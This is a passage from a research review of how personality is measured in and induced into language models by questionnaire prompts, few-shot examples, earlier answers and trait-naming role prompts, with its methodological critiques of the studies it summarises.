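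Models can also give favorable answers about other people, which self-presentation does not explain well. In *PACIFIC* (2026), a model inferred users' personality traits from their stated preferences. It recognised every high trait level but was right about low levels only 0 to 40 percent of the time. *PACIFIC* attributes this to training on human ratings, which may teach a model to treat a low score as an insult. Context still made a difference, because the model's accuracy recovered when it judged abstract answer choices instead of users.

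Training can account for a favorable profile, but a fixed habit of describing oneself favorably does not explain why GPT-4's scores change with the number of items in the prompt. Training would have to produce a habit that depends on context, which brings the two views closer together. A model could learn from human writing that people tend to describe themselves favorably in personality surveys, and then answer a survey the same way without any wish to impress. Salecha and colleagues call for research on how training data and preference tuning contribute to the bias. A direct test would be to repeat their experiment on one model before and after instruction tuning. If the base model's scores already became more flattering as the number of items grew, human text alone would be enough to produce the shift. If the shift appeared only after tuning, the developers' training would be the more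 likely cause.

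## Few-shot prompts: example answers and earlier answers in the prompt

When GPT-4 received twenty items in one prompt, its own earlier answers became part of the text it was continuing. Any answer already in the prompt can affect the next one. The example answers in a few-shot questionnaire prompt can come from three places:

- **Invented answers.** A researcher writes question-and-answer pairs that display a trait, usually to induce it.
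- **A real person's answers.** The researcher copies part of someone's completed questionnaire into the prompt and asks the model to predict the rest.
- **The model's own answers.** The researcher asks the items one after another and leaves each answer in the conversation.

Only the last of these aims at the model's default profile, and it is also the one that researchers least often describe as few-shot.

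### Why an example changes the next answer

Adding "I am the life of the party: 5" to the prompt changes the probabilities of the answers to the next item. There are three explanations for the direction of the change. The model may copy the option, because "5" has just appeared after a similar statement. It may continue the style of the earlier answers, for example by staying at the ends of the scale or keeping a cheerful tone. Or it may infer what kind of person is speaking and answer as that person would.

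A reverse-keyed item helps to separate these explanations. If the next statement is "I don't talk a lot", a model that copies its earlier answers gives another 5, which lowers the extraversion score. A model that infers an outgoing speaker gives a 1, which raises the score. A model that continues a style of extreme answers could give either. If the next item is "I make friends easily", all three explanations allow a 5, so that item cannot distinguish between them.

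Choi and Li (2024), in *PICLe*, put the third explanation into mathematical form. They treat a language model as a mixture of many characters, each with its own way of answering:

P(answer | prompt) = sum over characters of P(answer | prompt, character) × P(character | prompt)

An example answer changes the last term. In an invented case, the speaker is equally likely to be an outgoing character, who would give "I make friends easily" a 5 with probability 0.8, or a reserved one, who would do so with probability 0.2. With no example, the probability of a 5 is 0.5. If the prompt already contains a 5 for "I am the life of the party", which the outgoing character would give with probability 0.6 and the reserved one with probability 0.1, the probability that the speaker is outgoing rises to 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.1), or about 0.86. The probability of a 5 on the new item then rises to about 0.71. A model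 could match this formula without containing separate characters.

### One answered item before each question

Caron and Srivastava (2023), in *Manipulating the Perceived Personality Traits of Language Models*, tested the effect of a single example on two early models, BERT and the smallest version of GPT-2. They used a Big Five questionnaire with ten items for each trait and turned every item into a sentence with a gap, such as "I am ___ the life of the party". The model filled the gap with "never", "rarely", "sometimes", "often" or "always", scored from 1 to 5. BERT can fill a gap directly, but for GPT-2 they calculated the probability of the whole sentence with each of the five words and took the most probable version. With no example in the prompt, all the trait scores fell within 26 percentile points of the human median.

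The researchers then placed one completed item before each question. For extraversion, they might put "I am always the life of the party" before all ten extraversion items and calculate a new score. They repeated this for every item at five strengths, from "never" to "always", which gave 50 scores for each trait. Each example had an intended effect, from −2 for "never" to +2 for "always", with the sign reversed for items that count against the trait.

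For each example item, the researchers correlated the intended effect with the observed change in the trait score across the five strengths. The mean correlation was 0.40 for BERT and 0.54 for GPT-2, while the medians were 0.84 and 0.81. Most examples moved the score in the intended direction, but some moved it the opposite way, and their correlations near −1 pulled the means down. Each correlation is based on only five points and measures how consistently the score moved with the intended effect, regardless of the size of the change.

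Caron and Srivastava suggest that double negatives caused some of the reversals. One combination produced the sentence "I never don't like to draw attention to myself", which should indicate an outgoing person even though "never" and "don't" each suggest the opposite. The reversals were most common for GPT-2's extraversion, BERT's openness and both models' agreeableness.

### What the copying control leaves open

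Each example item was also one of the ten items being scored. For instance, the model read "I am always the life of the party" and then had to complete the same sentence, so it could raise the correlation simply by repeating the answer it had just read. Caron and Srivastava noticed this flaw and replaced the model's answer to the repeated item with the answer it had given without an example. The mean correlations fell to 0.25 for BERT and 0.40 for GPT-2 but remained statistically significant. The researchers warn against comparing the two sets of figures directly, because one answer in ten can no longer vary.

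This control shows that the effect does not come entirely from repeating an answer to the same item, but the model could still be copying the word into the other nine answers. Two of the ten emotional stability items count towards the trait and eight count against it. If a model gives the example's answer to every item, changing that answer from "never" to "always" lowers the emotional stability score, whichever item is the example. That is the intended effect when the example is one of the eight items about stress or moodiness, so those correlations are +1. It is the opposite of the intended effect for the other two, so those are −1. The mean is then 0.6 and the median is 1. Copying alone can therefore produce a high median, a lower mean and a group of reversals, without any inference about a person, and removing the repeated item changes none of these signs.

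Another of the paper's experiments allows a rough check. The researchers changed the sentences to the form "I ___ that I am the life of the party" and used the usual answers from "disagree" to "agree", leaving out "neutral". They give GPT-2's mean correlations for four traits:

| Trait | Items for and against | Mean correlation if GPT-2 copied every answer | Mean correlation observed |
|---|---|---|---|
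| Agreeableness | 6 and 4 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Conscientiousness | 6 and 4 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Emotional stability | 2 and 8 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Openness | 7 and 3 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The match is close, though four figures could agree by chance. BERT's results fit less well. Its correlations were 0.29 for emotional stability and 0.22 for extraversion, where copying would produce no change because five items count toward the trait and five against it. In the main experiment, copying alone would give a mean of at most 0.35, below the original figures for both models. Copying could therefore explain much of the effect, especially in GPT-2, but probably not all of it.

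Prompts with no answer options to copy provide stronger evidence against pure copying. Caron and Srivastava asked 404 people to complete the questionnaire and describe their personality in their own words. When the models were given a person's description as context, their scores correlated with that person's own scores at 0.39 to 0.48, depending on the model and on which descriptions the researchers kept. The researchers also had GPT-2 continue a text after an answered item. After "I never get stressed out easily. When I talk to others, I", it wrote "don't get stressed out much either". When the researchers used such continuations as new contexts, the trait scores correlated at 0.49 with those from the original answered items. This shows that the effect carries over into ordinary text, but a model could produce it just by repeating the topic of the previous sentence.

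### Examples that display a character

*Do LLMs Possess a Personality?* (Pan and Zeng, 2023) distinguishes explicit prompts, which describe the personality the model should adopt, from implicit prompts, which show it through example answers. The review *Self-assessment, Exhibition, and Recognition* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) adopts this distinction but also counts profiles of typical people as implicit. "Implicit" is therefore broader than "few-shot", since a profile need not contain any answers.

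Pan and Zeng used the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, a questionnaire that sorts people into 16 types using four either-or categories. They acknowledge flaws in its reliability and validity. Each of its 93 questions has two options, and they took the letter, A or B, to which the model gave the higher probability as its answer. Their implicit prompt contained three answered questions chosen to contradict the model's original type.

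The examples had little effect on two open models. Baichuan's scores did not change. Bloom's scores moved by one point in three of the four categories. Its type changed from ISTJ to INTP only because two of the new scores were tied, at 13 to 13 and 11 to 11, and the researchers counted the ties as N and P. Pan and Zeng report that ChatGPT follows both explicit and implicit prompts, but they give its scores only for the explicit prompt, which reduced its extraversion score from 12 to 1.

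Even a large change would have been hard to interpret, because all three examples given to Bloom had the answer B and all three given to Baichuan had the answer A. A model would have moved away from its original answers whether it copied the letter or adopted the character. Mixing the letters would have avoided this problem.

Choi and Li's experiments deal with the problem better. They used 99 personas, including personality traits, political views and moral beliefs, with 500 statements that fit each persona and 500 that contradict it. The model had to answer whether it would make each statement. Since half of the test statements contradict the persona, a model that always copied "yes" would be right only 50 percent of the time. Without examples, Llama-2 gave the persona's answer 65.5 percent of the time. Three randomly chosen examples raised this to 79.7 percent.

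Choi and Li then looked for better examples. They trained a copy of the model on statements from the persona and compared the two versions:

Value of an example = log P(example | persona model) − log P(example | original model)

The three statements with the highest values are typical of the persona but unlikely to come from the original model. Using them as examples raised Llama-2's score to 88.1 percent. Choosing the examples most similar to the test statement worked nearly as well, at 84.6 percent, so resemblance between statements may explain part of the benefit. This older model scored lower when the prompt told it to assume the persona instead of showing examples. It reached 53.9 percent when given only the persona's name and 74.9 percent when the prompt added a one-sentence description.

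The placement of the examples also matters. *RoleLLM* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2023) tested three ways of prompting GPT models to imitate fictional characters. One prompt contained only a description of the character. The other two added five relevant exchanges from a script, either in a single message or as earlier turns of the conversation, so that the character's lines appeared as the model's own past replies. GPT-4 ranked the answers to questions about five Chinese characters. It placed the version with past turns first 63.3 percent of the time, compared with 29.8 percent for the single message and 9.3 percent for the description alone. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the training of chat models, which makes them better at continuing a dialogue than at learning from a list of examples. The rankings reflect how well the model played the character and do not measure its traits.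 If the result also holds for questionnaires, a chat model's own earlier answers would affect it more than the same answers listed in a single message.

### A real person's answers

When a prompt contains a real person's answers to some items, researchers can check the model's answers to the remaining items against that person's own. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *From Five Dimensions to Many*, gave models the answers of 816 Chinese adults to a 20-item Big Five questionnaire. The models then answered nine other questionnaires on subjects such as anxiety, resilience and coping with stress, as each person would. The researchers compared the correlations between scales in the models' answers with those in the human data. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the human correlations explained 92 percent of the variation in the model's correlations.

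Copying cannot easily explain this result, because the models have to use answers about personality to answer questions on other subjects. Their written reasoning also supports the idea that they infer a person from the answers. They first summarised the 20 answers as a short description of the person, then used it to answer the new questions. Written reasoning may not show how a model reaches its answer, so Liu and colleagues also tested the summary in place of the 20 answers. The models matched the human data about as well with the summary alone as with the 20 answers, and better with both.

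However, Gemini's correlations between traits were about 1.4 times as strong as the human ones, though they had the same signs. If anxious people tend to be somewhat less resilient, for example, the model exaggerates that tendency. Liu and colleagues suggest that models leave out the random error in human answers. The result could also mean that models rely on a simplified idea of how traits go together.

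Predicting individual answers is much harder. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on predicting people's answers to a 50-item Big Five questionnaire with five options, where random guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. The best accuracy was 32.4 percent when the prompt gave only the person's demographics, 43.1 percent when it included their earlier answers in the original order, and 49.0 percent when it included their other answers. Example answers clearly add information about a person, but even with them the best model was wrong about half the time. Some of these errors were close, since the measure counts a 4 as wrong when the person answered 5.

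Some of the success may not depend on the individual, because people agree with certain items more than others and a model can often be right by giving the most common answer. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) separates this general pattern from the part of a person's answers that is specific to that person and question. People's own earlier answers to the same questions predicted more than half of this specific part, but a language model without those answers recovered only about a tenth. Predicting the average answer to each item scored higher than the model did. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* gives models people's social media posts and compares the models' answers with those produced without the posts and with general population tendencies. The models did not consistently reproduce how individuals answered.

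Researchers can also choose which answers to include. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method in which a model picks the five survey items that should best predict a person's answer to another question. The researchers then turn the person's answers to those items into a short description and call the prompt zero-shot. The same five answers would make a few-shot prompt if they were presented with their questions.

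### The model's own earlier answers

Miotto and colleagues tested what they call response memory. Alongside the HEXACO questionnaire, they gave GPT-3 a 21-item questionnaire covering ten values, in which it rated how similar it was to various imaginary people. They presented each item either on its own or with all the previous items and GPT-3's answers to them.

Without response memory, GPT-3 rated almost everything as important, with means from 4.51 to 5.95 on a scale from 1 to 6. It valued tradition and conformity highly but also independence and excitement, a combination the researchers found hard to imagine in one person. With response memory the profile became much more distinct:

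| Value | Separate prompts | With earlier answers | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 4.51 | 2.17 | 4.19 |
| Tradition | 5.12 | 2.74 | 4.37 |
| Power | 5.34 | 2.92 | 4.03 |
| Stimulation | 5.14 | 5.25 | 4.63 |
| Self-direction | 5.84 | 5.42 | 4.79 |

When GPT-3 could see its earlier answers, its scores for related values became similar, as the theory behind the questionnaire predicts. Miotto and colleagues conclude that GPT-3 answers more like a person with this response memory. The averages only partly support this, because the score for conformity was close to the human mean without response memory and far below it with response memory.

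The correlations between values also became much stronger, but they did not consistently match those found in people. Achievement and power had a correlation of 0.92, close to the human figure of 0.98, while stimulation and universalism (concern for the welfare of all people) had a correlation of −0.94, compared with 0.28 in people. Strong correlations would be expected if an early answer influences all the later ones, because a slightly different answer at the start of a run would then change many values together.

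In a larger test, *CAPE* (Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gave seven chat models the 120-item Machine Personality Inventory, either with each item in a new session or with all the items and answers in one conversation. The researchers ran each version three times, varying the temperature or some part of the prompt, and counted how often all three runs gave an item the same score. Keeping the earlier items and answers in the conversation usually increased agreement. When the wording of the options varied, GPT-3.5's agreement rose from 12 to 70 percent. In some cases agreement fell instead. GPT-4's dropped from 53 to 33 percent when the task instructions varied. For DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, agreement fell from 64 to 14 percent.

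Including earlier answers in the prompt also changed the models' personality profiles, especially those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. As the researchers kept more of the most recent answers in GPT-3.5's prompt, its profile moved closer to the one it gave with the full history, so the earlier answers were acting as few-shot examples.

Sandhan and colleagues tested how far the models copied earlier answers by falsifying the history. They recorded option C, "neither accurate nor inaccurate", as the answer to every previous item, although the models normally chose it for only two or three of the 120 items. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then chose C about 30 to 35 times, while Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B switched to it completely. The researchers conclude that the GPT models still rely partly on an intrinsic personality. These models did copy less, but a stable personality is only one possible reason. They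 might also avoid C because it rarely fits a clear statement.

A comparison of related items also suggests copying. The researchers examined 38 pairs of similar items and 73 pairs of opposites, such as "You distrust people" and "You trust what people say". The models were consistent on the similar pairs but often gave incompatible answers to the opposites. A respondent who repeats the same option would produce the same pattern. The measure is rough because it separates low from high scores at 2.5 on a five-point scale, so a neutral 3 counts as high.

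Sandhan and colleagues also varied the order of the questions, presenting them at random, grouped by trait or rotating through the five traits. The GPT models' profiles hardly changed, but those of Gemini and Llama did, especially when the questions were grouped by trait. Gemini and Llama were also the two models that had copied the false answers completely.

### When a questionnaire turns into a few-shot prompt

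When a researcher asks 120 items one by one in the same conversation, only the first answer is strictly zero-shot. By the last item, the prompt contains 119 examples that the model wrote itself. The researcher may still describe the method as zero-shot because nobody supplied any examples. The same is true when a single prompt contains several items: only the first answer is strictly zero-shot.

Consistent answers are weaker evidence of a stable trait when the prompt includes the model's earlier answers. Suppose a model is equally likely to answer the first extraversion item with a 2 or a 4, and then continues in line with that answer. Every run will look like a coherent person, but half the runs will describe an introvert and half an extravert. The items would agree because the model was imitating its own earlier answers, and a researcher who looked at only one run could mistake that agreement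 for a stable trait. Agreement between runs isn't conclusive either, since a model that always picks the same option also gets identical scores each time.

Sandhan and colleagues argue that a shared conversation is justified because people also remember their earlier answers and chatbots normally operate with a history. When models played 32 fictional characters, keeping the history brought their scores slightly closer to human ratings of those characters. GPT-4's average error fell from 6.67 to 6.42, compared with 8.21 for random answers. A shared conversation is therefore a reasonable way to study how a chatbot presents itself over a long exchange. But a person's traits exist before the first question, and a researcher can look for them outside the questionnaire. The closest equivalent for a language model is to ask each item in a new session, which the CAPE results show can produce a different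 profile.

Scores from separate sessions give a better estimate of a model's default profile than scores from a shared conversation, and the two should be reported separately. If they agree, the model's consistency cannot come only from imitating its earlier answers. A stricter test would replace those earlier answers with a coherent set from the opposite character, including reverse-keyed items, and check whether the later answers follow. Separate sessions are also better for comparing a model's questionnaire answers with its later behavior, because in a shared conversation the answers are still in the prompt.

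## Role-based prompts that name a trait

A role-based prompt can state the character that a few-shot prompt leaves implicit. The shortest version contains a single adjective, and *Neuron-based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models* (2024) lists one for each end of every Big Five trait, such as "extraverted" and "introverted" or "neurotic" and "calm". Longer prompts combine several adjectives, specify how strongly each one applies, or describe a person who has the trait. With any of these prompts, the researcher knows whether the trait score should rise or fall.

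### Personality Prompting, step by step

Jiang and colleagues expected several short descriptive sentences to work better than a single instruction. Their method, Personality Prompting, builds those sentences in three steps. For extraversion, the steps are:

1. The researcher writes a plain instruction, "You are extraverted."
2. The researcher turns it into a list of words that psychologists use for extraverts, such as "talkative", "outgoing" and "energetic". To induce a low level of the trait, a language model supplies the opposites.
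3. The model that will take the questionnaire receives the list and writes a short portrait of someone it fits. The portrait for extraversion describes a "very friendly and outgoing person" and mentions being "the life of the party".

The researchers then put the portrait before every questionnaire item. They compared this method with two simpler ones, using GPT-3.5 and the 120-item Machine Personality Inventory. The first gave only the plain instruction. The second used three words for each trait, which a search program had picked by testing candidates on GPT-Neo. Those words may not be the best ones for GPT-3.5, so the second method was a fairly weak baseline. The table gives the score for the trait each prompt was meant to raise.

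| Trait induced | No role | Plain instruction | Searched words | Personality Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.50 | 4.12 | 4.08 | 4.54 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.83 | 4.96 | 5.00 | 4.92 |
| Extraversion | 4.00 | 4.58 | 4.54 | 4.58 |
| Agreeableness | 3.58 | 4.46 | 4.50 | 5.00 |
| Neuroticism | 3.12 | 2.83 | 2.75 | 3.75 |

The portrait's biggest gain over the plain instruction was in neuroticism. GPT-3.5 scored 3.75 with the portrait but 2.83 when simply told that it was a neurotic person, which is below its default of 3.12. The portrait also produced higher scores than the plain instruction for openness and agreeableness, but not for conscientiousness (4.92 against 4.96), because a single adjective had already raised that score almost to the top of the scale.

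The plain instruction and the portrait both gave a mean extraversion score of 4.58, but the standard deviation across items was 1.15 with the plain instruction and 0.76 with the portrait. The plain instruction's figures would fit 21 items scoring 5, one scoring 3 and two scoring 1, so it probably produced the intended answer to nearly every item and the opposite answer to a few.

Jiang and colleagues also had GPT-4 reword each portrait five times. Averaged over the five versions, openness was 4.07 and extraversion 4.34, both lower than with the plain instruction. The portrait's advantage on openness therefore depended on one particular wording. Agreeableness, at 4.68, was still higher than with the plain instruction, but by less than with the original portrait. Neuroticism rose to 4.22, even further above its score with the plain instruction.

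### Spillover into other traits

A prompt that names one trait also changes the scores for others. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) calls this effect spillover. It is large in GPT-3.5's results with Personality Prompting:

| Trait induced | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.50 | 3.83 | 4.00 | 3.58 | 3.12 |
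| Openness | 4.54 | 3.50 | 3.92 | 4.25 | 2.12 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.33 | 4.92 | 3.08 | 4.29 | 1.75 |
| Extraversion | 3.58 | 4.54 | 4.58 | 4.29 | 1.58 |
| Agreeableness | 3.71 | 4.75 | 3.42 | 5.00 | 1.71 |
| Neuroticism | 3.54 | 3.88 | 2.86 | 3.92 | 3.75 |

The portrait of an extravert raised extraversion by 0.58 points. It also raised conscientiousness (from 3.83 to 4.54) and agreeableness by 0.71 each, and lowered neuroticism by 1.54. Three of the four traits that the portrait was not meant to change moved further than extraversion. Extraversion had less room to rise, since it started at 4.00, and a portrait that calls someone "friendly" could be expected to affect agreeableness. The rise in conscientiousness is harder to explain, because being the life of the party doesn't imply being organised.

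Much of the spillover seems to come from assigning any role at all. With the plain instruction, conscientiousness rose to 4.79 both when the prompt said "extraversive" and when it said "open". Agreeableness rose whichever trait the prompt named, and neuroticism fell to between 1.42 and 1.67 for every role except the neurotic one. This also explains the odd result for neuroticism. The neurotic role scored 2.83, far above the other roles, so the word "neurotic" did have an effect, but it only partly offset a general shift towards a calm and capable character. Jiang and colleagues did not include a control prompt that assigned a role without a trait, such as "You are a person", which would have separated the two effects.

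The plain instruction changed the other traits by 0.82 points on average and moved the intended trait in the right direction by only 0.58. Personality Prompting changed the other traits by 0.65 and moved the intended trait in the right direction by 0.95, so the portraits were also more selective. Selectivity depends on the model too. On Alpaca, a much smaller model, the portraits of an open, a conscientious and a neurotic person all raised extraversion more than the portrait of an extravert did.

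Four years later, *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* examined whether researchers can forecast spillover. The best predictor of a model's spillover was the spillover in other models after the same treatment, which suggests that spillover has a structure that models share. The pattern under system prompts resembled the pattern after fine-tuning on example texts, with a rank correlation of 0.58. The fine-tuning pattern also resembled the way related traits go together in people, but more weakly, at 0.32. In Qwen3.5-9B, a large part of the spillover did not depend on which trait the researchers had targeted. This finding comes from training rather than prompting, but it parallels the general shift in GPT-3.5's scores.

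### The essay test

To test whether a prompt changes more than questionnaire answers, Jiang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 five scenarios, one for each trait, and had it write short essays about how it would feel and what it would do. In the extraversion scenario, a friend is late for a party where the writer knows nobody. In the conscientiousness scenario, someone working late at the office notices a strange smell and a haze in the corridor. GPT-3.5 wrote one essay with a high-trait prompt, one with a low-trait prompt and one with no role.

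A hundred people compared the essays with the no-role version and judged whether the trait had gone up or down. Fifty rated essays produced with Personality Prompting and fifty rated those produced with the searched words. The table gives the percentage of raters who chose the intended direction, which would average 50 percent if they guessed.

| Trait | High: searched words | High: Personality Prompting | Low: searched words | Low: Personality Prompting |
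|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 63 | 77 | 53 | 90 |
| Conscientiousness | 70 | 73 | 42 | 45 |
| Extraversion | 82 | 90 | 82 | 92 |
| Agreeableness | 92 | 88 | 66 | 84 |
| Neuroticism | 58 | 68 | 70 | 74 |

Personality Prompting did better in nine of the ten comparisons, although several of the gaps are too small to mean much with fifty raters on each side. Extraversion was clear in the responses: the model prompted to be extraverted described introducing itself to the other guests, and the one prompted to be introverted described looking for a quiet corner.

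Neither method produced low conscientiousness. The writer who was meant to be careless looked for the source of the vapor, called building maintenance or the fire department, warned colleagues and evacuated. The essay for low agreeableness also ended politely. Its writer felt "angry and betrayed" that a housemate had painted the room, but promised to raise the matter respectfully.

This test was smaller than the number of raters suggests, because all fifty raters in a group judged the same ten essays. A figure such as 90 percent is therefore a precise estimate for one essay but weak evidence of how GPT-3.5 would write about another party. The researchers also left the plain instruction out of the essay test, even though it had matched the portrait on two traits in the questionnaire.

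### Nine levels of a trait

The prompts in Personality Prompting are written for a high or low level of a trait, while Serapio-García and colleagues wrote prompts for finer levels. They extended the psychologist Lewis Goldberg's list of opposite adjectives to 52 pairs (104 words), such as "silent" and "talkative" or "lazy" and "hardworking". The IPIP-NEO divides each Big Five trait into six narrower facets, and they matched the pairs to these facets. Where Goldberg's list did not cover a facet, a specialist in psychological testing wrote new adjectives for it.

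Qualifying words turn each pair into a nine-step scale. Level 1 of extraversion is "extremely introverted", followed by "very introverted", "introverted" and "a bit introverted". Level 5 is "neither introverted nor extraverted", and levels 6 to 9 run from "a bit extraverted" to "extremely extraverted". A prompt applies the same qualifier to all the adjectives for the trait. With a short biography and a simplified rating instruction, a level 8 prompt would be:

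> For the following task, respond in a way that matches this description: "I like to remodel homes. I'm very extraverted, very energetic, very talkative, very bold, very active, very assertive and very adventurous." Thinking about the statement "I love large parties", rate how well it describes you, from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (very accurate):

In the first experiment, the researchers set one trait at a time. They combined the 45 settings (five traits at nine levels) with 50 biographies to make 2,250 descriptions, and gave each model all 300 IPIP-NEO items with each description. They used only the 12 instruction-tuned models, whose answers had been reliable enough in earlier tests. In the second experiment, they set all five traits at once, each to level 1 or level 9. This gave 32 combinations, including unusual ones such as a person who is extremely anxious, organised and sociable.

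They report two measures. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if the scores always rise when the prompted level rises, and 0 if the two are unrelated. The distance is the gap between the median scores at levels 1 and 9, which can be at most 4 points. The table shows both measures averaged over the five traits.

| Model | Rank correlation, one trait | Distance, one trait | Distance, all five traits |
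|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 0.94 | 2.01 | 0.62 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | 0.97 | 3.02 | 2.38 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.96 | 3.67 | 2.53 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 0.75 | 1.55 | 0.70 |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 0.94 | 2.73 | 1.25 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.95 | 3.14 | 1.33 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.97 | 2.95 | 1.87 |
| GPT-4o | 0.97 | 3.54 | 2.52 |

All 12 models except Llama 2-Chat 7B had average rank correlations of at least 0.80. But a high rank correlation only means that the scores come in the right order. Mistral 7B Instruct reached 0.80 for extraversion, yet its median score rose only from 2.32 at "extremely introverted" to 3.10 at "extremely extraverted", a difference that a user would hardly notice. The distance between the median scores at the two extremes distinguishes the models much better, and within each family it grows with model size.

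Setting all five traits at once was harder for every model in the table. Spillover is one likely reason, because adjectives for the other four traits can now offset each trait's own. When prompts called for extremely low neuroticism, Llama 2-Chat 13B's median neuroticism score was still 3.79, on the anxious side of the scale. In those prompts, half the settings for each of the other traits were extremely low, so the description might also contain words such as "gloomy" and "unsure". GPT-4o separated the traits better, but its distance still fell by about a full point.

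*SAC* (Chittem, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) also uses adjectives to control the intensity of a trait, and extends the Machine Personality Inventory from five traits to 16. Finer traits allow more precise control in principle, but there are also more related traits that an instruction can change unintentionally.

### The social media posts

Serapio-García and colleagues then replaced the questionnaire in their prompts with a request for Facebook status updates. They used the same 2,250 descriptions with the largest model they had tested from each family. For each description, they asked Flan-PaLM 540B for 100 updates. They asked the other three models, Llama 2-Chat 70B, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct and GPT-4o, for 20 updates and repeated the request 25 times. They then scored the text for each Big Five trait with Apply Magic Sauce, a program trained to predict personality from people's status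 updates.

The rank correlation between the prompted level and the program's score averaged 0.68 for Flan-PaLM, 0.78 for Llama, 0.81 for Mixtral and 0.82 for GPT-4o. The lowest single result was 0.47, for Flan-PaLM's openness. Some of the posts show a trait without naming it. When prompted for extremely low conscientiousness, Flan-PaLM wrote as someone who had just woken from a four-hour nap and had spent all day playing video games. There is also spillover in the posts for extremely low extraversion, which mention anxiety and medication for depression. These have more to do with neuroticism than with introversion.

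The models' questionnaire scores also correlated with the scores for their posts, at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people. The researchers take this as evidence that the questionnaire measures something that also appears in the model's behavior. But the comparison makes the models look better than it should, because a model's answers and posts both follow the same list of adjectives, while people answer questionnaires and write posts without such a list. The prompted levels are also spread evenly from "extremely" low to "extremely" high, whereas most people are near the middle, and a wider range of scores usually produces a stronger correlation.

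Nature Machine Intelligence published a peer-reviewed version of the study in December 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits in large language models*. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025), co-author Serapio-García warns that a chatbot can report being very agreeable and still act aggressively in real tasks when given the same prompts.

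### Items about situations

*Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* introduces TRAIT, a test that asks a model what to do in a situation instead of asking it to describe itself. The researchers started with the 71 items of the Big Five Inventory and the Short Dark Triad, and GPT-4 expanded these into 1,600 descriptions of people that were more specific than the original items. For each description, the researchers drew 20 everyday situations at random from a large database of common-sense knowledge. GPT-4 then picked the five most relevant and wrote a scenario around each, which produced 8,000 questions in total.

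The item "I'm outgoing and sociable", for example, became a description of someone who prefers sociable hobbies to solitary ones, and then a scenario in which the speaker takes walks to clear their mind, but inviting friends has made the walks social instead of peaceful. Two of the four options are low in the trait and suggest walking alone or finding a quiet hobby. The other two are high in the trait and suggest continuing to walk with friends. A model's score for a trait is the percentage of the time it selects a high-trait option. Two psychologists checked 200 of the options and correctly identified them as high or low 97.5 percent of the time.

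The researchers tried three trait-naming prompts from earlier studies, one of them from Jiang and colleagues, and added an explanation of each trait. They report averages over the three prompts, so the results don't show which wording works best. The average score over eight traits, both levels and four models was 85.2, where 100 means that every choice fits the assigned level. GPT-4 scored 95.2, GPT-3.5 88.3, a small Mistral model 83.8 and Llama 2 7B Chat 73.3.

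Some traits were harder to induce than others. The models averaged 72.3 when told to be high in neuroticism and 79.8 when told to be high in psychopathy, compared with 85.6 for high-trait prompts overall. Low conscientiousness was also hard to induce. The researchers suspect that safety training makes psychopathy in particular hard to bring out, although high-trait prompts worked well for Machiavellianism (87.3) and narcissism (85.4).

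The high scores also need to be compared with a baseline. With no role, GPT-4 already scored 86 for agreeableness and between 0 and 11 on the three dark traits. Such a model would report low psychopathy without being prompted to, so a score near 100 for that prompt is weak evidence of control. Prompts for high neuroticism or low conscientiousness are better tests because the model has to depart from its default profile.

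### Good averages and wrong answers

A trait average can also hide individual items whose scores contradict the prompt. Kao and Volkova (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Alignment under Big Five Personality Prompting*, gave six models a high and a low prompt for each trait, such as "You have High Extraversion" and "You have Low Extraversion". The models then answered a 50-item questionnaire with ten items per trait. They ran each combination 100 times. An item score counted as a mismatch if it was 3 or more under a low-trait prompt, or 3 or less under a high-trait prompt. The averages in this table cover all five traits. The last column gives a mismatched item from the low-trait prompts and how often the mismatch occurred.

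| Model | Average, high-trait prompts | Average, low-trait prompts | Mismatched item |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 4.93 | 1.31 | "Am quick to understand things", 98% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 4.98 | 1.50 | "Insult people", 95% |
| Gemma 2 | 4.93 | 1.54 | "Insult people", 100% |
| Llama 3.2 | 4.39 | 2.02 | "Am quick to understand things", 89% |
| Mistral NeMo | 4.76 | 2.07 | "Feel comfortable around people", 92% |
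| Claude 3 Haiku | 4.42 | 2.97 | "Pay attention to details", 100% |

Gemma 2's average for low agreeableness was 1.33, close to the target of 1. Yet it did not agree that it insults people in any of the 100 runs. If the other nine items all scored 1, this one must have averaged 4.3. Gemma 2 therefore played a cold and unhelpful character who does not insult people, an exception that the average does not show. The prompt failed more broadly with Claude 3 Haiku, whose scores for low agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness were all above 3, not even in the lower half of the scale.

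Kao and Volkova conclude that models tend to give socially desirable answers when a prompt asks for a low level of a trait. That fits the item "Insult people" and matches the trouble TRAIT's researchers had with psychopathy. Other mismatches may instead reflect the ordinary meaning of the trait names. For low openness, all six models did worst on items about mental ability, such as having a rich vocabulary or difficulty with abstract ideas. The questionnaire uses these items to measure openness, but in everyday English a person who is not open to experience is set in their ways rather than unintelligent. Similarly, an introvert can feel comfortable around people.

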